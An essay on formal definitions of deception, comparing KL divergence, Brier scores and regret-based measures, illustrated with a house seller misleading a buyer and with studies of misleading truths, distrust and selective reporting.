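In 1989, Mark Schervish proved a theorem that connects the two measures by using many bets at once. (According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues first studied the idea in 1966.) The bets are tickets that each pay £1 if it rains. Their prices c run from £0 to £1, and Bob buys every ticket that costs less than his credence. The even bet is the same as two tickets at 50 pence each. Alice expects a ticket to lose £(c − 0.3) on average, so the more a ticket costs, the bigger the mistake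 she thinks Bob makes by buying it.

When Alice raises Bob's credence from x to y, he buys the tickets with prices between x and y. If we add up the losses she expects on them, and weight each ticket by 1/(c(1−c)), the total is exactly the rise in KL divergence:

KL(p||y) − KL(p||x) = the integral, from x to y, of (c − p) / (c(1−c)) dc

Here p is Alice's credence in rain. If every ticket instead has a weight of 2, the total is the increase in the Brier rule's squared gap, which is 0.04 for the first push and 0.36 for the second.

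So a divergence also measures damage to decisions, but over a range of possible decisions. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes this range as a portfolio of future yes-or-no choices, such as whether to invest or treat a patient, made by someone who doesn't yet know which she will face. Different scoring rules give these choices different weights. As *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, the logarithmic rule's weight grows without limit near probabilities of 0 and 1, so mistakes in decisions that call for near certainty count heavily. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face.

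The expected-divergence criterion has the advantage that neither Alice nor an observer checking for deception needs to know what Bob will do with his beliefs. If Alice misleads two buyers in the same way, her words are equally deceptive to both, even if only one was close to changing his mind.

The drawback is that the formula sets the weights without regard to the decision Bob has to make, which is what matters to him. Suppose he shows Alice a mushroom that they are each 0.9 confident is safe, and he would eat it only if he were at least 0.95 confident. She tells him it's fine, knowing that this will raise his credence to 0.97. He eats it, taking what she believes is a 1 in 10 risk of poisoning. The divergence rises by only 0.05 nats. If she is 0.9 confident that one team won an old football match and persuades him of the opposite, lowering his credence from 0.5 to 0.1, the divergence rises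 by 1.39 nats. *What counts as a lie?*, the online essay that derives the expected-divergence criterion, has no term for stakes. Someone who uses the criterion can still say that the remark about the mushroom was worse, but she needs something besides divergence to explain why.

### Kind lies

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of deception based on regret. They compare how well a listener does after hearing a speaker with how well he would have done by acting on his prior beliefs. They call the speaker deceptive if he does worse and "altruistic" if he does better. In their example, Sam, a seller, describes a house to Luca, a buyer deciding whether to go to a showing.

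If Luca's reward depends only on how well his choices turn out, a helpful lie is altruistic and so not deceptive. Few people use the word "deceptive" this way. Someone who lies to a friend to get him to his own surprise party has still deceived him. Sobel mentions a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain. Because Sobel separates deception from damage, he can say that the doctor deceived the patient for the patient's benefit.

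Improving someone's decisions by lying is also harder than it looks. If Alice pushes Bob's credence in rain further above her own, every additional ticket he buys is one she expects to lose money. The same holds for any choice between two options whose results depend only on what he does and whether it rains. So if Bob acts sensibly on his beliefs and Alice judges the results by his preferences, she can't expect to help him by pushing his credence directly away from hers. She needs some other reason for a kind lie, such as that the truth itself would be painful or that she expects him to choose badly even if he knows it.

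In either case, someone has to judge what is good for Bob before deciding whether Alice deceived him. If Alice makes that judgment, she can excuse many lies. Tarsney declined to measure deception against the truth because he wanted to avoid this kind of paternalism, but a measure based on the listener's welfare allows it again.

Abdulhai and colleagues think their framework can cover white lies and misleading truths with a carefully chosen reward function. One option is to reward the listener for having accurate beliefs. The surprise party would then be deceptive, but only because accuracy now counts as a benefit in itself.

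### False beliefs that change nothing

Suppose that after the sale Alice tells Bob that a famous poet was born in the house. She made this up. He believes it for the rest of his life, but it never affects anything he does. Alice plainly deceived him, even though Judy has no reason to erase the remark and it hasn't damaged him in Sobel's sense.

A defender of the decision-based view could answer that the belief might easily have affected Bob's decisions. He might have repeated the story to a buyer or paid for a plaque. Most beliefs could affect decisions in this way. If such possible choices are enough, the view now defines deception by a range of decisions Bob might have made, as divergence does, rather than by the decisions he makes. If only his actual choices count, whether Alice deceived him depends on whether he later acted on the belief, for example by ordering the plaque.

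Abdulhai and colleagues provide some evidence about which effects people have in mind when they call a speaker deceptive. They showed 50 people short exchanges between a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. The participants rated how deceptive each speaker was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and three versions of regret.

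| Situation | Regret about outcomes | Regret about beliefs | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all three situations, the ratings correlated more strongly with harm to the listener's beliefs than with harm to his outcomes. The combined measure correlated most strongly, but this is less impressive because the researchers used regression to learn how to combine the two. The correlations for nutrition advice are all weak. Even so, the results suggest that damage to decisions is part of what people mean by deception but not the main part. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, proposes a measure based on beliefs alone.

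Speakers may care about both the listener's beliefs and his actions. Sumers, Ho and colleagues model such a speaker in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. Earlier models had considered only one or the other.

A single conversation can make a listener's beliefs less accurate overall while improving those that bear on a decision. Suppose Alice admits to Bob that a house's roof leaks, which saves him from a bad purchase, but also tells him several false stories about the house's history. Abdulhai and colleagues raise this kind of case in their 2024 paper and leave open whether the speaker has been deceptive. Before using a divergence between Bob's beliefs and Alice's credences to answer that question, someone must decide whether to measure it for the roof, the stories or both together.

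## The speaker's model of the listener

Even once it is clear which questions to measure, the expected-divergence criterion requires Alice to predict what Bob believes and how he will interpret her words. She also has to consider whether his beliefs depend on the facts. For example, a buyer who has inspected the loft is more likely to believe the roof leaks if it does. Alice therefore needs the probability of combinations, such as the roof leaking *and* Bob being 0.8 confident that it does.

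### The patient and the cardiologist

A patient has symptoms that could come from either of two heart conditions. She and her cardiologist both start with a credence of 0.5 in each. She describes the symptoms honestly, knowing that he can infer far more from them than she can. She expects him to reach a credence of 0.95 in whichever condition she has, but she has no idea which one that is.

Before she speaks, their credences are the same, so the divergence is zero. Afterwards his are 0.95 and 0.05, one way round or the other, while hers are still even. In both cases the divergence of his credences from hers is

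0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = −0.32 + 1.15, or about 0.83 nats

The patient has deceived her doctor by being frank with him if we measure deception by divergence, but she has done the opposite if we measure it by surprise. She expects his surprisal on learning the truth to fall from 0.69 nats to 0.05, because he will be 0.95 confident of the right answer, whatever it is.

The two calculations give different weights to the same four possibilities.

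| Her condition | What he favours | His surprisal | Weight in the average divergence | Weight in the expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| first | second | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| second | second | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| second | first | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average divergence treats her condition and his diagnosis as unrelated, so it puts half the weight on cases where he misdiagnoses her, which she is sure he won't do. With those weights, his surprisal averages 1.52 nats, and subtracting her own average surprisal of 0.69 nats gives the 0.83 above.

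In general, let P(i, j) be the speaker's probability that answer i is true and that the listener is in state of mind j, with credences q_j. Then:

- The surprisal she expects of him is the sum of P(i, j) × (−ln q_j(i)).
- The average divergence is the sum of P(i) × P(j) × (−ln q_j(i)), minus her own expected surprisal, which his reaction doesn't affect.

The sums are equal if his state of mind is independent of the truth in her model, meaning that P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) for every pair. If this holds both before and after the statement, the two definitions must agree, but without independence they can agree only by coincidence.

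When the definitions disagree, the one in terms of surprise is the one to keep, because distance from the speaker's credences was meant to capture what she sees as a loss of accuracy. The patient doesn't see it as a loss, since she expects her doctor's surprisal to fall to 0.20 even if she thinks he will settle on the wrong condition one time in twenty. Krauss's expected epistemic damage avoids the problem because it is defined in terms of accuracy.

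### Listeners who could go either way

Another mistake is to average the listener's possible reactions and then compare that average with the speaker's credence. Suppose Bob asks whether the neighbours had permission for their extension. Alice has no idea, so her credence is 0.5. She says, "Well, you know what the council is like", and thinks this is equally likely to leave him 0.9 confident that they had permission or 0.9 confident that they hadn't, whatever the truth is.

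The divergence is 0.51 nats in either case, so the average divergence is also 0.51. Bob's average credence is 0.5, the same as Alice's, so the divergence between those two is zero. The average divergence is the right figure to use, because Alice can foresee that Bob will be overconfident one way or the other and won't end up with the average credence.

Because the logarithm is a curve, averaging the credences first can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it. When Alice thought there was a 3 in 4 chance that her remark about the surveyor would fool Bob, the average divergence was 0.87 nats, but the divergence of his average credence (0.35) was only 0.66 nats. The same applies to a crowd. If half the people at a rally become sure that a candidate will raise taxes and the other half become sure that she won't, the average belief may not change, even though she has misled many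 of them.

### Distrust and double bluffs

So far Bob has mostly trusted Alice. If he thinks she is nearly always wrong or lying, his probability r that her reports are right may be only 0.1. He then takes whatever she says as evidence for the opposite. The table shows how the divergence changes when Alice is 0.9 confident that the roof leaks and Bob starts at 0.5.

| Bob's r | Alice says it leaks | Alice says it is sound |
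|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.37 | +1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +1.39 | −0.37 |

If Bob is distrustful, the sincere report is deceptive and the false one gives him exactly her credence. The switch happens at r = 0.5, the same threshold *Masculinity and Lying* uses to classify senders in an experimental game. In that game, a sender can deceive by lying if he expects the receiver to follow his message with more than 50 percent probability, or by telling the truth if he expects a lower probability.

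A *double bluff* is telling the truth in order to be disbelieved. *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception* classifies it using three yes-or-no questions.

| Is it true? | Do they mean to deceive? | Do they expect belief? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | plain truth |
| no | yes | yes | simple deception |
| yes | yes | no | sophisticated deception |

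The classification has no row for someone who tells the truth, doesn't mean to deceive, and expects to be disbelieved. Suppose Bob asks Alice directly whether the roof leaks, and she says yes, knowing he will conclude that it doesn't. Her expectations are the same as a double bluffer's, so the criterion classifies both as deceptive, which is one of its least attractive results. She could have handed him the roofer's letter or said nothing, and if she deliberately avoided both, calling her deceptive may be fair. But if a truthful answer was the best she could offer, the label is unfair, and only her purpose distinguishes her from the bluffer.

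*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two Bayesian models of distrust. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source is no more informative than a coin toss, so at worst the listener ignores it. In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source can be *anti-reliable*, meaning that its claims are evidence for the opposite. For example, a buyer might take a used-car dealer's praise for one of two cars as a sign that the other is better. Both models imply that a listener should trust a source less after it makes an unlikely claim.

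In one set of experiments, people read claims such as a nurse specialist or a drug addict saying that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They gave a claim more weight when its source seemed more reliable, and they revised their view of the source depending on how expected the claim was.

This second effect can cause one honest statement to make the next one misleading. Suppose Bob is 0.95 confident that the roof is sound, and thinks Alice is equally likely to be reliable (r = 0.9) or anti-reliable (r = 0.1). She sincerely tells him that it leaks. The two possibilities cancel out, so his view of the roof doesn't change, but his probability that she is reliable drops from 0.5 to 0.14. If she then sincerely tells him that the boiler is faulty, his credence that it is faulty falls from 0.5 to 0.21. To foresee this, Alice needs a model of what Bob thinks of her reliability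 and how that changes as she talks.

A single number for reliability is also too simple for a source with a known interest. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* instead describes a source by the direction and strength of its bias and by its expertise. Suppose Bob's credence that a roof is sound is 0.5, and he thinks the seller always calls a sound roof sound and calls a leaking one sound 60 percent of the time. Her assurance that the roof is sound then raises his credence only to about 0.63, but if she admits to a leak, he will be certain of it.

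### When the speaker is wrong about the listener

The criterion depends on what Alice expects, so it gives the same result even if she is wrong about Bob. Suppose she tries a double bluff by telling him that the roof leaks. She expects the divergence to rise by 1.39 nats, but Bob trusts her, so it falls by 0.37 nats. The criterion still counts her statement as attempted deception, even though it informed him.

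*When intents to educate can misinform* describes *inadvertent paltering*, in which a speaker misleads people with true statements without wanting to or realizing it. A doctor might tell a patient that a drug doubles the risk of a rare disease, assuming that he knows how rare it is. If he doesn't, he may worry far too much. The doctor expected to improve his beliefs, so she wasn't deceptive by the criterion.

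That seems right for an honest slip, but it also excuses people who take care not to think about their listeners. Alice may have sold several houses with the same remark about the surveyor and never asked herself what buyers conclude from it. If she really has no expectation, the criterion can't count her as deceptive. The criterion could instead use the expectations a reasonable speaker would have had in her place, but then the doctor might also count as deceptive just for being bad at guessing what patients know. It seems better to call both of them careless and keep "deceptive" for speakers who foresee what their listeners will conclude, including those who partly foresee it and avoid thinking about it.

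### The cooperative speaker

In linguistics and psychology, the *rational speech act* model describes a speaker who tries to do the reverse of deceiving. She picks the words that she expects to leave a listener's credences closest to her own. The model has three layers. A *literal listener* rules out the situations in which an utterance is false and keeps his relative probabilities for the rest. The speaker chooses her words by predicting their effect on this listener. A *pragmatic listener* then works backwards from what she said to the situations in which she would probably have said it.

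Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, let the speaker be uncertain about the facts. She values a statement s at the sum of p × ln q_s, where p is her own distribution and q_s is the literal listener's after hearing s. This is minus the surprisal she expects of him, so the best statement leaves the smallest KL divergence between her distribution and his. Goodman and Stuhlmüller don't put it in those terms, but Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, derive the rule from the idea that speakers want to align listeners' beliefs with theirs. (Their printed formula for the divergence has an extra minus sign, so their speaker maximizes it.) They put the speaker's distribution first because the listener is supposed to adopt her view. The speaker in these models doesn't always choose the best statement,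 and a parameter α sets how strongly she favours better ones.

The same goal can explain why honest people are vague. Suppose Alice expects 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 people at a viewing, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. If she says "between 18 and 22", a listener with no other information spreads his credence evenly, and the divergence is 0.14 nats. If she says "around 20", he has to guess the range she means. If he thinks she is equally likely to mean exactly 20, 19 to 21 or 18 to 22, his probabilities peak at 20 much as hers do, and the divergence is only 0.01 nats. If she said "exactly 20", the divergence would be infinite. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) and *Explaining vague language* (2024) develop this argument, and the second aims to show that a vague sentence sometimes beats every precise alternative.

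The pragmatic listener matters most for deception. Suppose Alice knows that all three of her bedrooms are damp, and Bob thinks that any number from zero to three is equally likely. She tells him that *some* of the bedrooms are damp, which is true. If Bob takes this literally, he rules out zero and assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the other numbers. His surprisal on learning the truth falls from 1.39 nats to 1.10.

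A pragmatic Bob considers what else Alice could have said. If one or two bedrooms were damp, "some" would be the only true choice among "none", "some" and "all". If all three were damp, "all" would have been three times as informative, so with α = 1 she would have said "some" only a quarter of the time. His probability for three damp bedrooms therefore drops from 1/4 to 1/9, and his surprisal rises to 2.20. Alice's remark is deceptive if she expects him to reason like this, but not if she expects him to take her literally.

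Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested whether people draw this inference only when the speaker is in a position to know. Fifty participants read short scenarios, for example one in which Laura has received three letters, says how many she has looked at, and reports that some of them have checks inside. They then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers. When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, there was no reliable difference. (These results leave out trials in which participants didn't accept the intended account of what Laura knew.)

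A second experiment with another fifty people used numbers. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a check, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not reliably more on one than on two, since the unopened letter might contain another. Listeners seem to keep track of the speaker's knowledge in some detail. A speaker who wants to mislead by implication therefore has to consider what her listener thinks she knows.

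Listeners also allow for the speaker's motives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, added a persuasive goal to the model. Their speaker wants both to inform the listener and to raise his probability for the conclusion she favours. A listener who suspects this expects her to use her best evidence, so he takes weak evidence as a sign that she has nothing better.

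They tested the idea with 723 participants in a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant tries to convince a judge that the average length is above five inches, and the other argues that it is below. Each can reveal one stick. The participants first predicted which sticks the contestants would show, and then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", they rated that contestant's side 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other third rated it 50.1 on average.

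A true fact that supports a conclusion can make people less confident in it, even when no one suspects a lie. If Alice believes her roof is sound but offers Bob only faint praise of the gutters, he may well conclude that the roof leaks.

### When the listener knows the speaker's policy

If Bob knows exactly how Alice decides what to say, she can still mislead him on particular occasions, but on average he must gain from listening to her.

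To prove this, let P(x) be the probability of each state of the world x, and suppose the listener's prior matches it. The speaker's *policy* is the probability that she sends each signal m in each state. A listener who knows the policy can work out P(x|m), the probability of each state given the signal. When the state is x and the signal is m, his surprisal falls by ln P(x|m) − ln P(x). Averaging over every combination of state and signal gives

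average gain = sum of P(x, m) × ln(P(x|m)/P(x)) = sum over signals of P(m) × KL(P(·|m)||P)

The average gain is called the *mutual information* between state and signal. It can't be negative, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the signals are independent of the state.

Signaling System 1.2, in which terrestrial and amphibious females send each other's signal two times in nine, makes a good test.

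| What the female does | Share of encounters | Male's probability for her true type | Fall in his surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic female sends signal 3 | 9/27 | 1/3 → 1 | 1.10 |
| Terrestrial or amphibious female sends her usual signal | 14/27 | 1/3 → 7/9 | 0.85 |
| Terrestrial or amphibious female sends the other type's signal | 4/27 | 1/3 → 2/9 | −0.41 |

The weighted average is a gain of about 0.75 nats. But when an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male loses 0.41 nats, even though he knows the policy perfectly. Fallis and Lewis let their receivers respond as if they knew the sender's strategy, so that none of their examples depend on ignorance. They point out that someone can deceive us at poker even when we know she sometimes bluffs.

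This partly answers the executive who asked whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows about it. His listeners may not lose anything on average, but a speaker usually knows which state she is in. If the amphibious female had credences, she would expect signal 1 to move the male's beliefs further from the truth, and the criterion would count it as deceptive. The male can't see this because he has to average over the states he can't tell apart, so after each signal he expects to be better informed than he was.

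Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, prefers to look at the whole policy. He argues that sender and receiver jointly manage a communication channel, and that definitions like Skyrms's wrongly count some perfectly cooperative ways of managing it as deceptive. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* observes that this approach draws attention to different things than a focus on individual signals does. Bob can use the average gain to decide whether to keep listening to Alice, and the criterion to assess what she did to him on a particular occasion.

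Bob's protection depends on his getting the policy right. If he updates to q(·|m) when the correct probabilities are P(·|m), the average gain becomes

mutual information − sum over signals of P(m) × KL(P(·|m)||q(·|m))

The second term is the listener's average loss from misunderstanding the speaker. Suppose half of all roofs leak, and Alice calls every roof sound. Her words then carry no information, so the first term is zero. If Bob thinks she is right 90 percent of the time, his credence that the roof is sound goes to 0.9 when it should stay at 0.5, and he loses 0.51 nats on average. A speaker can mislead people *on average* only if they are wrong about her policy, whether she caused that mistake or they had already made it.

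*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who try to anticipate each other. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange, with a penalty for distance. The seller sees her choice, infers which fruit she prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. The simplest buyer chooses the fruit that is worth the walk, which reveals her preference. A buyer who can model the seller's inference also considers the later price, and her choices carry less mutual information about her preference. A seller who models this second kind of buyer is suspicious of her choices. The simulation didn't directly reward hiding preferences or being sceptical; both behaviours arose from the agents' pursuit of fruit and better prices.

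### Selective reporting

In the house sale, Alice could mislead Bob with a single true remark, or by choosing which of many true observations to pass on. *Algorithms of Deception!* illustrates this with short computer programs. A random process produces the numbers 1 to 4 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. A program called Reporter receives the results and passes on a report. Another program, called Audience, takes each report at face value and uses the reports to estimate the probabilities.

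One version of Reporter reports every 4 but only a fifth of the other results. Another reports every result but describes each 1 and each 4 as "1 or 4", which Audience counts as half a 1 and half a 4. The table gives Audience's estimates from 100,000 results.

| Number | True probability | After filtered reports | After merged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
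| 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

No individual report is false, yet Audience ends up expecting a 4 at least four times too often. The essay then imagines Audience as someone whose life's work fails because the 4s don't appear, and each Reporter as someone who sold her a product that she bought in proportion to the estimated frequency of 4s. The Reporters sincerely defend themselves, one by insisting that everything he reported was true and the other by insisting that he can define a word however he likes.

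Knowing the policy would help Audience more with selective reporting than with merged categories. If she knew that four fifths of the 1s, 2s and 3s were missing, she could multiply their counts by five and recover the true probabilities. If she knew that "1 or 4" covered two different results, she could work out that their combined probability is 0.56, but she could not work out from the reports how to divide it between them. This difference counts against the suggestion, made by a commenter on the essay, that merging categories is just another form of selective reporting because each Reporter passes on only part of the evidence.

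It is harder to say whether the sincere salesmen were deceptive. The essay suggests that deception is communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate than honest reports would have, so the salesmen need not have noticed anything. The expected-divergence criterion would also require each man to have some idea of how Audience turns reports into estimates. A program of a few lines has no such idea, but a salesman who deals with customers every week probably does, even if he has never put it into words.

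### How people choose what to reveal

*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) examines whether people who want to hide something think about how much their listener trusts them. It began with a pilot study in which 96 psychology students imagined seven awkward situations. In one, a man's wife asks if he gambled in Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 on other games. The students could choose between two lies, two uninformative answers, two misleading truths (such as "I won $2000 playing Poker") and the full truth. They chose the full truth 37 percent of the time, a misleading truth 37 percent, an uninformative answer 15 percent and a lie 10 percent.

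Ransom and colleagues suggest that saying nothing useful makes people suspicious, whereas a misleading truth sounds cooperative. The risk is that a suspicious listener will ignore the implication and use the facts. They tested this with a treasure game in which participants played a pirate. The pirate and an explorer both see four maps, and only the pirate knows which one is genuine. He must give the explorer a hint by marking a few places where treasure really is buried, so he can't lie. He has three hints to choose from:

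- A helpful hint rules out every map but the genuine one.
- An uninformative hint fits all four maps and doesn't point to any of them.
- A misleading hint looks very like one of the false maps, but depending on the trial it also rules out none, one or two of the four.

In the first experiment, 120 students each played 30 rounds. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, and the uninformative hint was the most popular overall. To vary the explorer's suspicion, the researchers told participants that between one and five of the six sailors who might have sent the hint were deceivers. The number they were told had no detectable effect on their choices (p = 0.11).

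The researchers wondered whether the number of deceivers had been too hard to keep in mind, so in a second experiment they told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. They recruited 98 adults online and analysed the 76 who seemed to understand the task. This time, participants misled far more often when the explorer expected a hint from a teammate, and otherwise tended to choose the uninformative hint. They were again less willing to mislead when doing so revealed more.

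The statistical tests treat all 3,600 choices in the first experiment, and all 912 in the second, as if they came from different people, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants could use a fact about the explorer's trust when they were told it, but not when they had to infer it from the make-up of a crew. This null result matters because Alice also has to infer Bob's trust, in her case from his face.

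Ransom and colleagues also built a modified rational speech act model of the game. The probability that their sender picks a hint is proportional to the probability the receiver would then give the genuine map, raised to the power α. A helpful sender has α = 1 and a careless one has α = 0. A deceptive sender, who wants to hide the truth, has α = −1, so he favours hints that leave the receiver least likely to find the genuine map. The receiver estimates α while guessing the map. In simulations, the deceptive sender misled less when the misleading hint ruled out more maps and when the receiver was less trusting. Participants did the same in the second experiment.

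## Which distance, over which questions, compared with what

Even if Alice predicts Bob's reaction perfectly, whether her statement counts as deceptive can depend on how we measure the gap between their credences, which questions we include, and what we compare Bob's new beliefs with.

Suppose Bob has noticed a stain on the ceiling and is 0.75 confident that the roof leaks. Alice, who is 0.9 confident, says flatly, "The roof leaks." Bob assumes that no seller would admit this unless she were sure, so his credence rises to 0.995. The table shows the gap between their credences on three measures, and what the gap would be if Bob became certain.

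| Measure of the gap | Bob at 0.75 | Bob at 0.995 | Bob at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by Alice's credences | 0.07 | 0.21 | infinite |
| Squared gap (from the Brier rule) | 0.0225 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| KL divergence, weighted by Bob's credences | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.105 |

Alice's statement is deceptive under the usual KL divergence, because by that measure Bob went from a little too doubtful to far too sure. But the squared gap between his belief and hers shrank, and it would have shrunk even if he had become certain.

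The two measures disagree because the squared gap depends on the differences between credences, while KL divergence depends on their ratios. The difference between Bob's credence and Alice's shrinks from 0.15 to 0.095. But Bob's probability that the roof is sound drops from two and a half times Alice's 0.1 to a twentieth of it. If the roof is sound, his surprisal will be 5.30 nats instead of 1.39. Even weighted by Alice's probability of 0.1, that increase outweighs the 0.28-nat reduction if the roof leaks. She could have raised his credence that the roof leaks to about 0.977 before the KL divergence rose above its starting value.

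If Bob becomes certain, the formula includes the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. The divergence is infinite whenever a listener rules out something the speaker thinks at all possible, so Alice would get an infinite score even if her credence were 0.999999. That result is hard to accept, but it should seldom arise, because a listener who conditionalizes on what Alice said becomes certain only if he was certain already or thinks she can't be wrong. Short of certainty, the divergence grows slowly. It is 0.37 nats when Bob's credence is 0.999, about the same as when he had no idea, and 1.06 nats when he leaves a one in a million chance that the roof is sound.

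The last row of the table reverses the order of the distributions, giving KL(q||p) instead of KL(p||q). This is the extra surprisal Bob expects Alice to have, so it doesn't measure the damage she expects to do to him. It also fails for the most straightforward lies. If Alice is certain that the roof leaks and Bob isn't, KL(q||p) is infinite both before and after she lies to him. Both are good reasons to put the speaker's distribution first. Choosing between KL divergence and the squared gap is harder, because they both come from strictly proper scoring rules.

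### The dispute over the Brier rule

Fallis and Lewis list Levinstein, Roche and Shogenji among the defenders of the logarithmic rule, and Joyce and Pettigrew among the many defenders of the Brier rule.

Some arguments for the Brier rule try to show that it is the only acceptable measure of inaccuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes two of them. Leitgeb and Pettigrew assume that inaccuracy increases with the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between a person's credences and the truth. The encyclopedia objects that they give no reason for using this distance instead of, for example, the sum of the unsquared gaps. (That sum has problems of its own. If exactly one of three propositions is true, someone who gives each of them zero credence scores 1, which is better than the 4/3 for someone who gives each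 of them 1/3.)

D'Agostino and Sinigaglia assume that inaccuracy depends on the differences between credences and the truth. According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear why it shouldn't depend on their ratios instead, which would allow a logarithmic measure. So their argument assumes an answer to the same question that the verdict on Alice's flat assertion depends on.

The main argument against the Brier rule concerns evidence that rules out a falsehood. Lewis and Fallis first raised it in 2016 and develop it in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*. Suppose a detective knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder. Tom did it, but she gives him a probability of only 1/7 and the others 3/7 each. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. Her probabilities become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick.

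She has surely made progress, and her surprisal on learning the truth falls from 1.95 nats to 1.39. But her Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.13, because the rule penalizes her for concentrating so much probability on Dick. If there are more suspects, each innocent one starts out three times as likely as Tom, and she clears them one at a time, her Brier inaccuracy keeps rising until only Tom and one other suspect are left. It then drops to zero when she clears the last one.

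Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. In 1887, Michelson and Morley ruled out one of the two leading theories of the ether, the medium through which physicists thought light travelled. The truth, that there is no ether, seemed unlikely at the time. If a physicist had given it a credence of 0.04 and split the rest equally between the two theories, the experiment would have raised her credence in the truth to about 0.08, but also raised her Brier inaccuracy from 1.38 to 1.69.

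A defender of the Brier rule can say that this physicist was unlucky. She was right to expect the experiment to make her more accurate, but it left her 0.92 confident of a falsehood. Lewis and colleagues find this a very odd description of the Michelson-Morley experiment. They also give an example in which the scientist doesn't become nearly certain of a falsehood. In 1999, she is 0.45 confident that autism has environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine (the truth), 0.5 confident that it has no environmental causes, and 0.05 confident that the vaccine is a cause. When studies rule out the vaccine, her credence that there are no environmental causes rises only to 0.53, but her Brier inaccuracy still goes up slightly.

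Park defends the Brier rule in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*. He accepts that evidence improves a person's credences if it favours the truth over every falsehood. But Fallis and Lewis measure how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis by the ratio of its new credence to its old one. Park argues that other measures are available, and that the Brier rule satisfies a version of the principle based on one of them. This dispute, like the arguments for the Brier rule, depends largely on whether one compares credences by their ratios.

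The objection matters for deception because the Brier rule can make an honest remark deceptive. Suppose Alice knows that the roof is causing a damp patch, while Bob gives this a probability of 1/7 and gives 3/7 each to a burst pipe and condensation. If she truthfully tells him that a plumber has ruled out the pipe, her remark is deceptive by the Brier rule but informative by the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule seems right here. Bob could still complain that she didn't mention the roof, but he would be objecting to the omission rather than to her remark.

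Many epistemologists want a measure of inaccuracy they can use to prove that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. According to Lewis and Fallis, the simple logarithmic rule can't be used this way, and the version that can, which also scores a person's credence in each falsehood, has the same trouble with eliminated suspects as the Brier rule. The simple rule's limitation matters little here, because the expected-divergence criterion already assumes that Alice's and Bob's credences are probabilities.

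But the argument from eliminated suspects doesn't show that Alice's flat assertion was deceptive. A third strictly proper rule, the *spherical rule*, divides the credence in the truth by the square root of the sum of the squared credences. Lewis and Fallis note that it handles eliminated suspects correctly. But it agrees with the Brier rule about the flat assertion, since the extra inaccuracy that Alice expects of Bob under this rule falls from 0.020 to 0.005 when his credence goes from 0.75 to 0.995. Anyone who calls her deceptive has to appeal instead to the harm of being almost certain and wrong. On Levinstein's view of scoring rules, that harm depends on the decisions Bob expects to face.

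### How large a rise should count?

If any rise in divergence counts as deception, Alice can hardly speak to someone who already agrees with her without deceiving them. Suppose she and Bob are both 0.9 confident that the roof leaks, and she expects a remark about the weather to raise his credence to 0.91. The divergence would rise from zero to 0.0006 nats. Nobody would call this deception, and Alice can't predict Bob's credences that precisely.

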